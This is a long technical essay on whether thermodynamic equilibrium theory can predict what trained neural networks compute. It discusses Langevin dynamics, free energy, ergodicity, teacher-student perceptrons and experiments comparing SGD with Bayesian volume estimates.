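# When the thermodynamics analogy for predicting trained networks from their objective holds

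## What equilibrium physics leaves out, and what a network must satisfy to allow the same

Statistical mechanics derives the behaviour of bulk matter from the motion of its molecules. A litre of air holds about 2.7 × 10²² molecules, and nobody can measure all their positions and velocities. The pressure can be predicted without those measurements, because it is the same for practically every arrangement of the molecules compatible with a given temperature, volume and number of molecules.

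Some researchers hope to treat trained neural networks in the same way. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its architecture is the pattern in which the weights connect its units. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network performs on a set of examples. Large networks have billions of weights, and working out from them what a network will do is slow and uncertain. Objective-level prediction would use the loss function, the data and the architecture to predict what the trained network does, without anyone inspecting the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes a related hope under the name "learning mechanics".

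### The analogy, row by row

| In a gas | In a network | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Positions and velocities of the molecules | Weights | Molecules of one gas are identical; each weight has its own place in the architecture |
| Energy | Loss | The loss depends on the training data and changes with them |
| Heat | Gradient noise | Heat pushes equally in all directions; gradient noise does not |
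| Pressure | The function computed | Pressure is one number; a function has an output for every possible input |

A complete setting of the network's weights corresponds to a microstate of the gas, which is a full list of its particles' positions and velocities. A macroscopic variable is a quantity that many microstates share, such as pressure in the gas, or loss, accuracy or the function computed in the network. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) gives the first three pairings as part of a longer dictionary. It has no entry for the fourth row, the function computed, which is where most of the practical interest lies because people care far more about what a network will do than about its loss.

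Heat enters the comparison through the way networks learn. In stochastic gradient descent (SGD), each step takes a random batch of S examples, computes the gradient of the loss on that batch (the direction of steepest increase) and moves the weights θ a little way against it:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_k)$$

Here η is the learning rate, which scales each step. Gradient noise is the difference between the gradient on a batch and the gradient on all the data. A smaller batch size S increases this noise, and a higher learning rate increases its effect on the weights, so the effective temperature of training grows roughly as η/S. Many training recipes also use weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)|θ|² to the loss and shrinks every weight by a small fixed fraction at each step.

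### Langevin dynamics and the Gibbs distribution

Physicists have a cleaner process than SGD for which they can work out the end state. Langevin dynamics is gradient descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction and at every point:

$$d\theta = -\nabla L\,dt + \sqrt{2T}\,dW$$

The term dW is a random kick and T is the temperature. Imagine a great many copies of the network running at once, with density p(θ, t) in weight space. Two things move the density around. The gradient carries copies downhill, and the noise spreads them from crowded regions to empty ones. Together they make a current

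$$J = -p\,\nabla L - T\,\nabla p, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial t} = -\nabla\cdot J$$

Setting the current to zero gives ∇ ln p = −∇L/T, and therefore

$$p(\theta) \propto e^{-L(\theta)/T}$$

This is the Gibbs distribution, in which a microstate of energy E has probability proportional to exp(−E/T). The copies end up there because the average loss minus T times the entropy of p (a measure of how widely the copies spread) keeps falling until they do. Its rate of change is −∫|J|²/p dθ, which is negative unless the current J is zero everywhere, and among smooth distributions only the Gibbs distribution has zero current.

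The argument requires the total of exp(−L/T) over all weights to be finite, but for many networks it is infinite. For example, a ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so multiplying its incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged. Low-loss settings therefore extend to infinity, and no normalisable Gibbs distribution exists. Weight decay, which practitioners treat as a setting to tune, makes an equilibrium possible by penalising large weights.

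SGD would also reach this end state if its noise were equal in all directions and constant across weight space, but Huang and Deng stress that it is neither. Langevin dynamics is therefore the ideal case, and how far real training departs from it has to be measured.

### Free energy: why the loss alone does not settle the outcome

Suppose that training reaches the Gibbs distribution exactly. It is tempting to conclude that the network will be whichever one has the lowest loss. Ice shows what is wrong with that. Liquid water has more energy than ice, and ice still melts above 0 °C, because the molecules have vastly more ways of being liquid than of being solid. The quantity that is lowest at equilibrium is the free energy,

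$$F = U - TS$$

with U the average energy, T the temperature and S now the entropy, which for a group of equally likely microstates is the logarithm of the volume they occupy. If two groups of weight settings A and B have free energies F_A and F_B, the odds of finding the network in A rather than B are exp(−(F_A − F_B)/T).

Suppose two bowl-shaped valleys, A and B, are equally deep in a space of 1,000 weights, and the walls of A curve half as sharply as those of B in every direction. Valley A is then √2 times as wide along each of the 1,000 axes, so its volume is 2⁵⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰) times as large. For the two valleys to be equally probable at equilibrium, B would have to be deeper than A by about 347 times the temperature.

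The same reckoning applies to functions. All weight settings that compute one function f have the same loss, so (leaving weight decay aside) the probability of f at equilibrium is

$$P(f) \propto V(f)\,e^{-L(f)/T}$$

where V(f) is the volume of weights that compute it. Networks with more weights than training examples can usually fit the training data perfectly, and in many different ways. For all those perfect fits the loss factor is identical and drops out. What remains is V(f), which depends on the architecture and not on the loss at all. So even a completely successful equilibrium theory would not license the inference from "this behaviour gets the lowest loss" to "this is the behaviour training will produce". Two behaviours that tie on the training set can differ by a hundred orders of magnitude in volume.

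Volume also depends on the coordinates used to measure it. Rescaling ReLU units can change a valley's curvature arbitrarily without changing the function the network computes. Huang and Deng raise this as a difficulty for the common claim that flat valleys generalise better (do better on new examples). Under Langevin dynamics, the relevant coordinates are the ones in which the noise is equal in every direction. For a real optimiser, one has to work out which coordinates are relevant.

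### Four conditions

Four things have to be true before a physicist's shortcut works on a network, and each can fail while the others hold.

Convergence means the statistics of training have stopped changing. A flat loss curve is weak evidence of convergence, since the weights can keep drifting long after the outputs have settled, as they do in some image classifiers.

Ergodicity means that one long run visits states in the proportions given by the equilibrium distribution. A marble at rest in one of two bowls has converged, but it is not ergodic, because its position depends on where it was dropped. The practical measure is the mixing time, the number of steps after which the starting point no longer affects the distribution of outcomes. Mathematicians can often prove that Langevin dynamics is ergodic, but mixing may still take too long to happen in practice. The time to cross a barrier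 of height ΔL grows as exp(ΔL/T), so a barrier of 20T multiplies the time by about 5 × 10⁸, and one of 40T by about 2 × 10¹⁷. A run behind such a barrier is in a metastable state, which is not equilibrium but can outlast any training budget. The symptom to look for is path dependence, where runs with the same objective produce networks that generalise differently.

Detailed balance means that every transition is as frequent as its reverse, or in the notation above, that J is zero everywhere. Convergence does not guarantee it. When a cup of tea is stirred steadily, the flow pattern stays the same but the tea keeps circulating. Physicists call the corresponding condition a non-equilibrium steady state, and Huang and Deng think that SGD often ends in one because its noise is uneven and varies across weight space. A steady distribution still exists, but exp(−L/T) no longer describes it, and to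 calculate it a theorist needs to know the noise at every point of weight space as well as the loss.

Concentration means that relative fluctuations shrink as the number of components grows, until almost all microstates have nearly the same aggregate properties. A single molecule in a warm box can satisfy the other three conditions, but its velocity at a given moment is still unpredictable. Concentration matters because the other three conditions yield a distribution over networks, and a laboratory deploys one network. Without concentration, even a correct theory can give only probabilities for how that network will behave.

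The sum of N independent quantities, each with mean m and standard deviation s, has mean Nm and standard deviation s√N, so its relative fluctuation is (s/m)/√N. For the molecules in a litre of air, 1/√N is about 6 parts in 10¹². For a billion independent weights it would be about 3 parts in 10⁵, which is five million times larger but still very small.

But weights are not independent, because training adjusts all of them to reduce the same loss on the same dataset, and a change in an early layer alters the gradient for every layer after it. If pairs of weights have an average correlation of ρ, the relative fluctuation cannot fall below about (s/m)√ρ, however large N becomes. With ρ = 0.01, a billion weights average out no better than a hundred independent ones would.

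Molecules also interact, but their forces are short-range, so a gas behaves almost as if it consisted of many separate pieces. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) traces the proof of this and notes the exceptions, a finite number of temperatures at which the system may undergo a phase transition. Weights have no comparable notion of distance, since any two of them can interact through the output. But in very wide layers, the units can become nearly independent. For a network trained by gradient descent with equal noise added by hand, and under some convexity assumptions, Huang and Deng report that the units become independent as the width grows, with an error per unit that shrinks as one over the width. That theory averages over units, each with all its weights, so the N in the square root is the number of units, which is far smaller than the number of weights.

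### Does even a gas need ergodicity?

The analogy would fail if it required a network to be strictly ergodic, because a training run cannot sample any appreciable part of a space with a billion dimensions. Philosophers of physics still dispute whether a gas has to be ergodic, and the answer directly affects how much we should require of a network.

The textbook argument is that ergodicity explains why statistical mechanics works. A pressure gauge responds slowly, so its reading is an average over time, while the theory computes an average over microstates. Ergodicity makes the two averages equal for every observable and almost every starting point.

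But many systems obey the theory without being ergodic. The molecules of a solid oscillate around fixed places in a lattice and never reach most of the states their energy permits. An ideal gas of non-interacting particles, the standard classroom example, is not ergodic either. According to *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008), John Earman and Miklós Rédei argued in 1996 that ergodicity cannot satisfactorily explain thermodynamic behaviour because it is not necessary for it. Some other property must be responsible for that behaviour in systems that are not ergodic, and perhaps in ergodic systems too.

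The mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin had already proposed a candidate in the 1940s, the large number of particles. His argument requires much less than strict ergodicity. The observables need only be sums of one contribution per particle, as total energy and pressure are, and a small set of starting points can be exceptions. For N particles that do not interact, he proved that the probability of a time average differing from the equilibrium average by a relative amount c₁N^(−1/4) or more is at most c₂N^(−1/4), with both constants of order one. N^(−1/4) is about 2.5 parts in a million for a litre of air and about half a per cent for a billion components. The proof uses nothing about how the particles move. Singh (2011), in *How and why does statistical mechanics work*, concludes from arguments of this kind that ergodicity is irrelevant to equilibrium.

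Lucente, Baldovin and colleagues (2026), in *Khinchin's ergodicity and typicality in statistical mechanics*, applied the idea to systems that are as far from ergodic as possible. One was a chain of 1,000 particles joined by ideal springs, which has as many conserved quantities as particles because the energy in each mode of vibration never changes. They started the chain far from equilibrium by exciting only some of the modes, then followed one particle. Over a long enough time, its momentum took on the bell-shaped distribution that equilibrium theory predicts. They also simulated a Toda chain of 256 particles, which has nonlinear springs and also has a full set of conserved quantities. The average energy of a 16-particle stretch, measured from one long trajectory at each temperature, matched the equilibrium value, but the specific heat of the same chain did not and depended strongly on the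 starting condition.

That last result, the one most relevant to networks, suggests that some observables of a system can stop depending on its starting state while others still depend on it. It therefore makes sense to ask which of a network's properties no longer depend on initialisation, since there may be no single answer to whether the whole network has equilibrated.

A third camp, which holds the typicality view, argues that equilibrium microstates fill nearly all of the available space, so a system that starts outside them can hardly avoid entering that region and staying there. Critics answer that a region's volume doesn't by itself make a system move into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* makes a related complaint about definitions of equilibrium that rest on counting arrangements, because they would assign an equilibrium state even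 to a system in which nothing ever changed. Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the approach to equilibrium in Boltzmannian statistical mechanics*, separates three versions of the typicality explanation and rejects two of them for leaving out the dynamics. With Charlotte Werndl, he has instead defended a weakened form of ergodicity, in which a system may fail to be ergodic on some small region. *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013) makes the case for gases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach covers some systems but not large classes of others.

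I think the critics of typicality are right about networks, because the dynamics may not have enough time to reach equilibrium. This problem is easy to miss in a gas. Each molecule in air collides billions of times a second, so hardly anyone has to ask whether the gas will reach equilibrium.

Training starts from random weights with a high loss, and a low-temperature Gibbs distribution assigns almost no probability to such weights. Khinchin's theorem allows exceptions with probability this small, so it doesn't guarantee that training reaches equilibrium.

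His restriction on observables matters as much. The output of a network with one wide hidden layer is a sum with one term per hidden unit, which is the form the theorem requires. But the response to a rare input may depend on only a handful of units, too few for their individual variations to average out. Lucente and colleagues describe the physical counterpart in chains with irregular springs, where vibrations can stay confined to a few neighbouring particles. When the confinement is strong, there is no reason to expect the local energies to reach their equilibrium values.

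### Lillicrap and Kording's objection

Scepticism about the gas comparison also comes from people who favour explaining networks by how they come about. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but nobody can put the millions of trained weights into words. They conclude that the objective, the learning rule and the architecture are the right level for understanding such a network, and recommend that neuroscientists study brains in the same way.

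Yet Lillicrap and Kording reject the argument, made by some neuroscientists, that the brain should have a compact description because a gas can be described by its temperature and pressure. They answer that the atoms of a gas are identical, exchangeable and have short memories, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that reaches back to the animal's birth. They also argue that a handful of variables cannot contain the enormous number of facts that adults have learned from the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them.

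They can consistently endorse a compact account of how a network is trained and doubt that one exists for the trained network. Predicting a network from its objective fits neither case neatly, because it starts from how the network is trained and makes claims about the trained network.

Their objection concerns brains, and some parts of it apply to artificial networks better than others. Exchangeability holds better in a network than in a brain. The units of a hidden layer usually start as random draws from one distribution, and swapping two of them along with their connections leaves the network's function unchanged. But different layers are not exchangeable, and neither are the weights that a language model assigns to particular words. Units also keep their roles, whereas molecules trade velocities when they collide. A unit that has come to respond to cats' ears may go on doing so for the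 rest of training.

Memory is the more serious difficulty. In the theory of very wide networks, where exchangeability is exact, a single representative unit can replace the whole layer. Huang and Deng point out that the equation for this unit contains a memory term, so the unit's next step depends on its history as well as its present state. Because the number of units is large, the theory can still make definite predictions for the layer as a whole without inspecting the weights. But it does so without assuming equilibrium, and it needs the initialisation and the course of training as inputs.

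The argument from content applies to the fourth row of the table. Unlike a single pressure reading, a function that encodes millions of facts is too complex for any short formula to produce. This objection only partly applies to the Gibbs distribution, because the data enter it through the loss and it can be correct without being compact. But an answer that a person can use has to be about something coarser than the whole function, such as its accuracy or whether it shows a particular behaviour.

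Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020), in *If deep learning is the answer, then what is the question?*, are less enthusiastic about explaining networks by architecture, learning rule and cost function. They find that this approach gives neuroscientists little guidance on which design choices to test, and that even in machine learning it is hard to trace how design leads to performance. They also observe that networks of infinite size are often easier to interpret than small ones, because their learning is more stable and is not diverted by bad local minima. Large numbers help in the same way with a gas. They also describe a case that separates the two sides of Lillicrap and Kording's objection. In deep linear networks (networks whose units only add and multiply by constants), training from small initial weights produces internal representations that mirror the network's behaviour. Training from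 large initial weights also produces correct behaviour, but the internal representations are idiosyncratic and still depend on the starting point, which cannot be seen from the behaviour.

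## The binary perceptron, where the equilibrium theory is exact

A perceptron is a network with a single output unit. It multiplies each of its N inputs by a weight, adds the products, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. In the binary perceptron every weight is +1 or −1, so there are 2ᴺ possible networks. Physicists have solved the equilibrium of this system and mathematicians have since proved the solution correct, so we can compare an exact theory with what algorithms find.

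The standard problem involves two binary perceptrons. The teacher has randomly chosen weights w* and labels αN random examples. The student has to find weights w that reproduce all the labels, and its loss is the number of labels it gets wrong. At zero temperature, the Gibbs distribution gives equal probability to every student that makes no mistakes and zero to all the others. The overlap between student and teacher is

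$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i w_i^*$$

R equals 1 for a perfect copy of the teacher and is close to 0 for a student picked at random. A student that matches 85% of the teacher's weights has R = 0.7.

The overlap also determines how often the student is wrong on new examples. The two weight vectors make an angle of arccos(R), and each network divides the input space along a plane perpendicular to its own vector. They disagree about inputs that fall between the two planes. With random inputs and large N, this happens in a fraction

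$$\varepsilon = \frac{\arccos R}{\pi}$$

of cases, which is 50% at R = 0 and 25.3% at R = 0.7. R is therefore a macroscopic variable that tells us all we need to know about the student's accuracy.

### Counting the students that fit

How many examples does it take to eliminate every student except the teacher? The number of students with overlap R is about exp(N s(R)), where the entropy per weight is

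$$s(R) = -\frac{1+R}{2}\ln\frac{1+R}{2} - \frac{1-R}{2}\ln\frac{1-R}{2}$$

Each of these students gets a random example right with probability 1 − ε, and all αN examples right with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). The expected number of students that fit everything is therefore

$$\exp\left(N\left[s(R) + \alpha\ln(1-\varepsilon)\right]\right)$$

At R = 0.7 the entropy is 0.423, and each unit of α subtracts 0.292. The exponent becomes negative when α exceeds 0.423/0.292, or about 1.448. Other overlaps give lower thresholds, so the expected number of wrong students tends to zero as N grows if α is above this value.

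Eric Baum and Yuh-Dauh Lyuu made the first rigorous argument of this kind in 1991. In *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, they proved that 2.0821N examples are enough to single out the teacher. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, then located the counting threshold at α = 1.44797. Above that threshold, the expected number of wrong students falls as 2^(−c√N), where c is a positive constant.

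The square root comes from the students closest to the teacher. A student that differs from the teacher in a single weight has an error of about 2/(π√N), which is 2% for N = 1,000. With 1,448 examples it makes about 29 mistakes on average, and its chance of making none is roughly e⁻²⁹. The teacher is therefore at a narrow minimum of the loss, because even the smallest possible change to its weights causes many mistakes, whereas a small enough change in a network with continuous weights would cause hardly any.

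### From the average training set to the typical one

The counting argument gives only an upper limit, because a few unusual training sets can dominate an average. Suppose one training set in e^(0.05N) leaves e^(0.1N) wrong students and all the others leave none. The expected number is then e^(0.05N), although almost every training set leaves none. Similarly, for the perceptron at α = 1.3 and N = 1,000, the formula above gives about 6 × 10¹⁸ wrong students with R near 0.7, but a typical training set of that size leaves none.

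To describe the typical case, one has to average the logarithm of the number of fitting students, Z, instead of Z itself. Physicists do this with the replica method, which starts from the identity

$$\ln Z = \lim_{s\to 0}\frac{Z^s - 1}{s}$$

For a whole number s, Zˢ is the number of groups of s students that all fit the same training set. Theorists can calculate the average of Zˢ, which depends on how much the students in a group overlap with one another and with the teacher. They then extend the formula from whole numbers down to s = 0, a step that has no general justification.

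Géza Györgyi used this method in 1990 and found a sudden jump to perfect learning. *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), by Haim Sompolinsky, Naftali Tishby and Sebastian Seung, reported such a jump for perceptrons with discrete weights. The threshold is usually given as α ≈ 1.245. According to *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025), exponentially many students fit a typical training set below this threshold, but only the teacher does above it. The fitting students below the threshold are isolated from one another, and the teacher differs from the rest only in its performance on new examples.

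The proof came much later. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, showed that the replica formula is correct for a broad class of single-layer problems. For large N, the average of ln Z/N converges to the highest value that the function

$$f(q, r) = \psi(r) + \alpha\Psi(q) - \frac{rq}{2}$$

takes at its stationary points. Here q is the overlap, r is an auxiliary variable, ψ depends on the distribution of the teacher's weights, and Ψ depends on the labelling rule. From the best q one obtains the lowest error that any method can achieve. Their value for the threshold is 1.249, slightly above the older figure.

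The proof gradually turns the original problem into separate one-variable problems and tracks how the free entropy (ln Z/N) changes. The leftover terms vanish because the overlap concentrates. The theorem assumes independent input values with zero mean, unit variance and a finite third moment. It also assumes that the student is given both the labelling rule and the distribution from which the teacher's weights came, and the formula does not hold without that information.

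### Why training can miss the equilibrium

So the equilibrium theory is exact and its macroscopic variable concentrates, but mixing can still be too slow. The difficulty is easiest to see at high temperature, a case that Wolfgang Kinzel treats in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*. Training there is a Monte Carlo procedure, which can flip one weight at a time and sometimes accepts flips that increase the number of mistakes. When T is large the replica method becomes unnecessary, and the free energy per weight, divided by T, is simply

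$$g(R) = \frac{\alpha}{T}\,\varepsilon(R) - s(R)$$

Both terms vanish at R = 1, so the teacher always has g = 0. When α/T is below about 1.70, another minimum with a smaller overlap has negative g. Above 1.70, the teacher has the lowest free energy, but the other minimum remains until α/T reaches about 2.08.

At α/T = 1.9 and N = 1,000, the formula gives equilibrium odds of roughly 10²⁵ to 1 in favour of the teacher. But a randomly initialised student starts near R = 0 and settles into the other minimum, at R ≈ 0.675, where it gets 26% of new examples wrong. To reach the teacher, it has to cross a barrier at R ≈ 0.93, where g is 0.018 higher. This barrier multiplies the waiting time by roughly e^(0.018N), or 6 × 10⁷. At N = 10,000, the factor exceeds 10⁷⁷. Increasing N therefore makes the equilibrium prediction sharper but also makes equilibrium take longer to reach.

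Something similar happens without noise when α lies between about 1.245 and 1.49. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues compared the best achievable error with the performance of generalized approximate message passing (GAMP), an algorithm that keeps an estimate and an uncertainty for every weight and repeatedly revises them using all the examples. For large N, a single overlap qᵗ describes its progress after t rounds:

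$$q^t = 2\psi'(r^t), \qquad r^t = 2\alpha\Psi'(q^{t-1})$$

GAMP can stop only at stationary points of f, so the equilibrium formula also predicts where it ends up. The equilibrium solution is the stationary point with the highest f. GAMP starts with almost no overlap and stops at the first stationary point it reaches, which corresponds to an imperfect student for α up to about 1.493. Physicists had calculated this threshold decades earlier as the point where the imperfect solution disappears, but had not connected it to an algorithm's performance.

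The difficulty may persist to higher α for sampling algorithms. An earlier analysis argued that metastable states exist up to at least α ≈ 1.628 and speculated that methods based on Gibbs sampling would not find the teacher below that value. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* lists four algorithms that solve the problem, but only when α is outside the range from about 1.0 to 1.5. Logistic regression, a standard classification method, did worse than GAMP in Barbier and colleagues' simulations, even with hand-tuned settings, and was still imperfect close to GAMP's threshold.

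The difficulty is computational, since the data already identify the teacher and a search through all 2ᴺ students would find it. Nobody has proved that every fast algorithm must fail in this region, but Barbier and his co-authors know of none that beats GAMP there and tend to think none exists.

Similar gaps appear for other rules. *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning* (2021) reports a gap for a committee machine, a network that combines the outputs of several perceptrons. Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues found another for the "symmetric door" rule, in which the label depends on whether the weighted sum is large or small in absolute value.

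| Rule, with weights of ±1 | Examples per input at which the best student becomes perfect | Examples per input at which message passing becomes perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron | 1.249 | 1.493 |
| Symmetric door | 1 | 1.566 |
| Committee of two perceptrons | 1.54 | 1.99 |

For the symmetric door, GAMP does no better than guessing until there are about 1.36 examples per input. An ordinary network with two hidden layers used far more data and many more iterations, but learned the rule only approximately.

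The gap depends on the distribution of the teacher's weights. When some weights are zero and the rest are Gaussian, the best achievable error falls smoothly as the amount of data grows. GAMP achieves this error at every α, and logistic regression comes very close. *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron* (2022) finds a similar contrast with three classes, where weights of ±1 produce a hard region.

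Inside the hard region, a prediction based only on the objective's equilibrium would be wrong, because it would predict a perfect student where known fast algorithms produce a mediocre one. We can still make a better prediction without inspecting any weights, but only if we know which algorithm trained the student and that it started far from the teacher.

### Multilayer networks trained with Langevin noise

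Multilayer networks with continuous weights are harder to solve, and their equilibrium theories rely on more assumptions. Seroussi, Naveh and Ringel (2021), in *Separation of Scales and a Thermodynamic Description of Feature Learning in Some CNNs*, considered networks trained on squared error by Langevin dynamics, with a vanishing learning rate and weight decay. At equilibrium, the outputs f on n training examples with targets y have the distribution

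$$p(f) \propto p_0(f)\,\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{\mu=1}^{n}(f_\mu - y_\mu)^2\right)$$

where σ² is the strength of the noise and p₀(f) is the probability that random weights, with a spread set by the weight decay, produce the outputs f. It is the formula for P(f) from the previous section, with p₀ in place of the volume V(f).

When a network's layers are infinitely wide, p₀ is a Gaussian whose covariance is called the kernel. The kernel measures how similarly the network treats each pair of examples, and the architecture fixes it before training. Such a network can fit the data but cannot learn features, meaning its hidden units do not adjust to the parts of the input that matter for the task.

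Seroussi and colleagues analysed networks whose layers are wide but finite. The units still average out, and each layer affects its neighbours only through two kernels, one for the inputs to its units and one for their outputs. Training now changes the kernels, and a closed set of equations determines by how much. The change is proportional to the training error times n², divided by the width. Because n² can be much larger than the width, the features can change substantially from their random initial state even in a network wide enough to keep random fluctuations small.

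They tested the equations on 20 fully connected three-layer networks that learned from a small teacher network. In the first layer, the variance of the weights along the teacher's direction grew to two or three times its infinite-width value, while the variance along other directions stayed the same. The predictions became more accurate as the layers widened. They also tested a two-layer convolutional network, which applies the same small sets of weights (its channels) to each patch of the input. The theory predicted this network's error well, even where the error was about half that of an infinitely wide network. With 1,600 examples, the theory was accurate at 320 channels, whereas a simple correction to the infinite-width theory would have needed many more than 633 channels.

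To reach equilibrium, the convolutional networks trained for at least 300,000 epochs (passes through the data) and the fully connected ones for 7 million. In the deeper convolutional networks, the input layer could remain correlated with its earlier state for a million epochs or more. No single run could sample the equilibrium distribution, so the researchers pooled 98 networks with different initialisations in one experiment and 234 in another.

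They checked that different initialisations led to the same training-loss statistics. This is evidence that the loss equilibrated, but weaker evidence that the slow input layer did, since one quantity can equilibrate while another does not, as in the Toda chain.

The group of 234 consisted of five-layer networks trained on 2,048 photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The researchers based the learning-rate schedule on the trial runs with the lowest loss. The theory has no rigorous proof, and they used the experiment to test its assumptions, not to predict accuracy. Correlations between layers and between channels were mostly around 10⁻³, as the theory requires, and the inputs to the units were close to Gaussian except along the dominant directions of the early layers.

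Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, extended the teacher–student calculation to multilayer networks with about as many examples as weights. Each layer's width is proportional to the number of inputs d, and the number of examples grows as d². With fewer examples, theories of such networks tend to reduce to those of much simpler models.

The main calculation assumes independent Gaussian inputs, labels with random noise, and a student that has the teacher's architecture and knows the distributions of its weights and noise. The researchers also extended it to correlated inputs and tested it on images of handwritten digits. With three or more hidden layers, the calculation requires activation functions with no constant, linear or quadratic part, which excludes the standard ones. The researchers believe the formulas are exact in some cases, including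 this one, but are unsure about others. In one case with a rigorous answer, the predicted free entropy was within about 1% of it.

The theory predicts two phases. With little data, the best student learns a quadratic approximation of the teacher without reproducing any of its hidden units. Above a threshold amount of data, individual student units begin to align with individual teacher units, a process called specialisation. The units with the most influence on the output align first, and shallow layers need less data to specialise than deep ones.

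As in the binary perceptron, algorithms can fail to find the best solution. The paper argues that, for many teachers, specialisation takes a time that grows as exp(cd), where d is the number of inputs and c is a positive constant below 1. If c were 0.1, going from 150 to 300 inputs would multiply the time by about 3 million. When the output weights took only a few discrete values, the tested algorithms, including Monte Carlo sampling and Adam (a widely used variant of gradient descent), did not find the specialised solution. The simulations that matched the predicted optimum for a network with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units had started close to the teacher, which is impossible when the teacher is unknown.

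The theory's equations have solutions besides the equilibrium one, and these predict the error of the trapped algorithms, exactly for some and approximately for Adam. But the theory doesn't describe how learning proceeds. For example, it predicts that fixing the output weights in advance doesn't affect the error at equilibrium, and the results of the sampling experiments are consistent with this. Fixing them does change how Adam learns, and explaining that would require a theory of the dynamics.

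## Small classifiers, and whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume

For networks that fit their training data perfectly, equilibrium theory reduces to the rule that training should find each function with probability proportional to its volume in weight space. Researchers can test this rule directly on small classifiers.

Let S be the training set and P(f) the probability that randomly drawn weights compute the function f. For functions that fit S, the rule predicts

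$$P_B(f\mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{\sum_{g\ \mathrm{fits}\ S} P(g)}$$

Statisticians call P(f) the prior and P_B the posterior, where B stands for Bayes. One can test the prediction by training the same network many times from different random initial weights, recording how often each function appears, and comparing those frequencies with P_B.

### A million training runs

In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) made this comparison for small classifiers. It is impossible to record a function's output for every possible input, so they recorded each network's predicted labels on a small test set, usually 100 images with two possible labels each. They counted two networks as the same function if all these labels matched. Even this coarse definition allows 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) different functions that fit the training data.

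In the main experiment, the researchers trained a network with two fully connected hidden layers of 1,024 units to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They repeated the training a million times, stopping each run after the first epoch in which the network classified every training image correctly. They also tested convolutional networks on pictures of clothes, an LSTM, which reads text in sequence, on film reviews, and a small fully connected network on measurements of the ionosphere. Some experiments replaced SGD with one of four variants, including Adam.

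P_B is harder to estimate. If a network labelled images by tossing a coin, it would fit 10,000 of them once in about 10³⁰¹⁰ attempts. Mingard and colleagues therefore used the Gaussian distribution of outputs in the infinite-width limit, known as a Gaussian process, with kernel K. Conditioning it on known labels takes only linear algebra. With training labels y of ±1 and a small noise variance σ², the outputs on the test images have mean and covariance

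$$\mu = K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}y, \qquad \Sigma = K_{EE}-K_{ES}(K_{SS}+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}K_{SE}$$

where E stands for the test images and S for the training images. The researchers drew a million samples from this distribution and took the sign of each output as the label.

SGD and the Gaussian process produced nearly the same functions. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under each method, and a function's two probabilities typically differed by less than a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.70% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the Gaussian-process draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

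An average function that fits the training set has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, so agreement within a factor of ten is striking. But this agreement has been checked over only a small part of the range. The Bayesian probabilities span hundreds of orders of magnitude and fall steeply as the number of test errors rises. A million runs cannot detect a function that appears less than once in a million, so the direct comparison covers at most six orders of magnitude. Mingard and colleagues say that their claim about SGD's behaviour at lower probabilities is a conjecture.

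The 913 functions also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so they could estimate the probability of several errors occurring together by multiplying the images' individual error rates. If SGD and the Gaussian process had similar error rates on each of the 100 images, that alone would produce most of their agreement across the functions.

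The Gaussian process leaves out everything that depends on finite width, including feature learning. With squared error, it also conditions on outputs close to +1 or −1, which is stricter than requiring the right sign, so its P_B is not exactly a share of the weights that classify the training set correctly. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, requires a further approximation, and the match was looser. The experiments therefore compared SGD with the volume in an idealised version of the trained network. Even so, the Gaussian process matched SGD better than the neural tangent kernel did, although the tangent kernel is a theory that describes gradient descent, in infinitely wide networks with a vanishing learning rate. The functions that the tangent kernel found covered only 65.8% of SGD's probability.

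### Where training departs from volume

Mingard and colleagues call the remaining differences second order. They are small on a scale of thirty orders of magnitude, but they matter in practice. With Adam and cross-entropy, the test error was 1.13% for batches of 32, 2.20% for batches of 128 and 2.67% for batches of 512. Quadrupling the learning rate at a batch size of 512 reduced the error to 2.14%, almost the same as at 128, and also made the probabilities of the most common functions similar to those at 128. We would expect this if the ratio of learning rate to batch size, η/S, acted as a temperature, since the ratio is the same in both cases. With squared error, however, larger batches generalised better.

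The departures became much larger when the researchers randomised 20% of the training labels. Test error was then 13.4% for SGD and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the Bayesian probability, but only 24.3% of SGD's.

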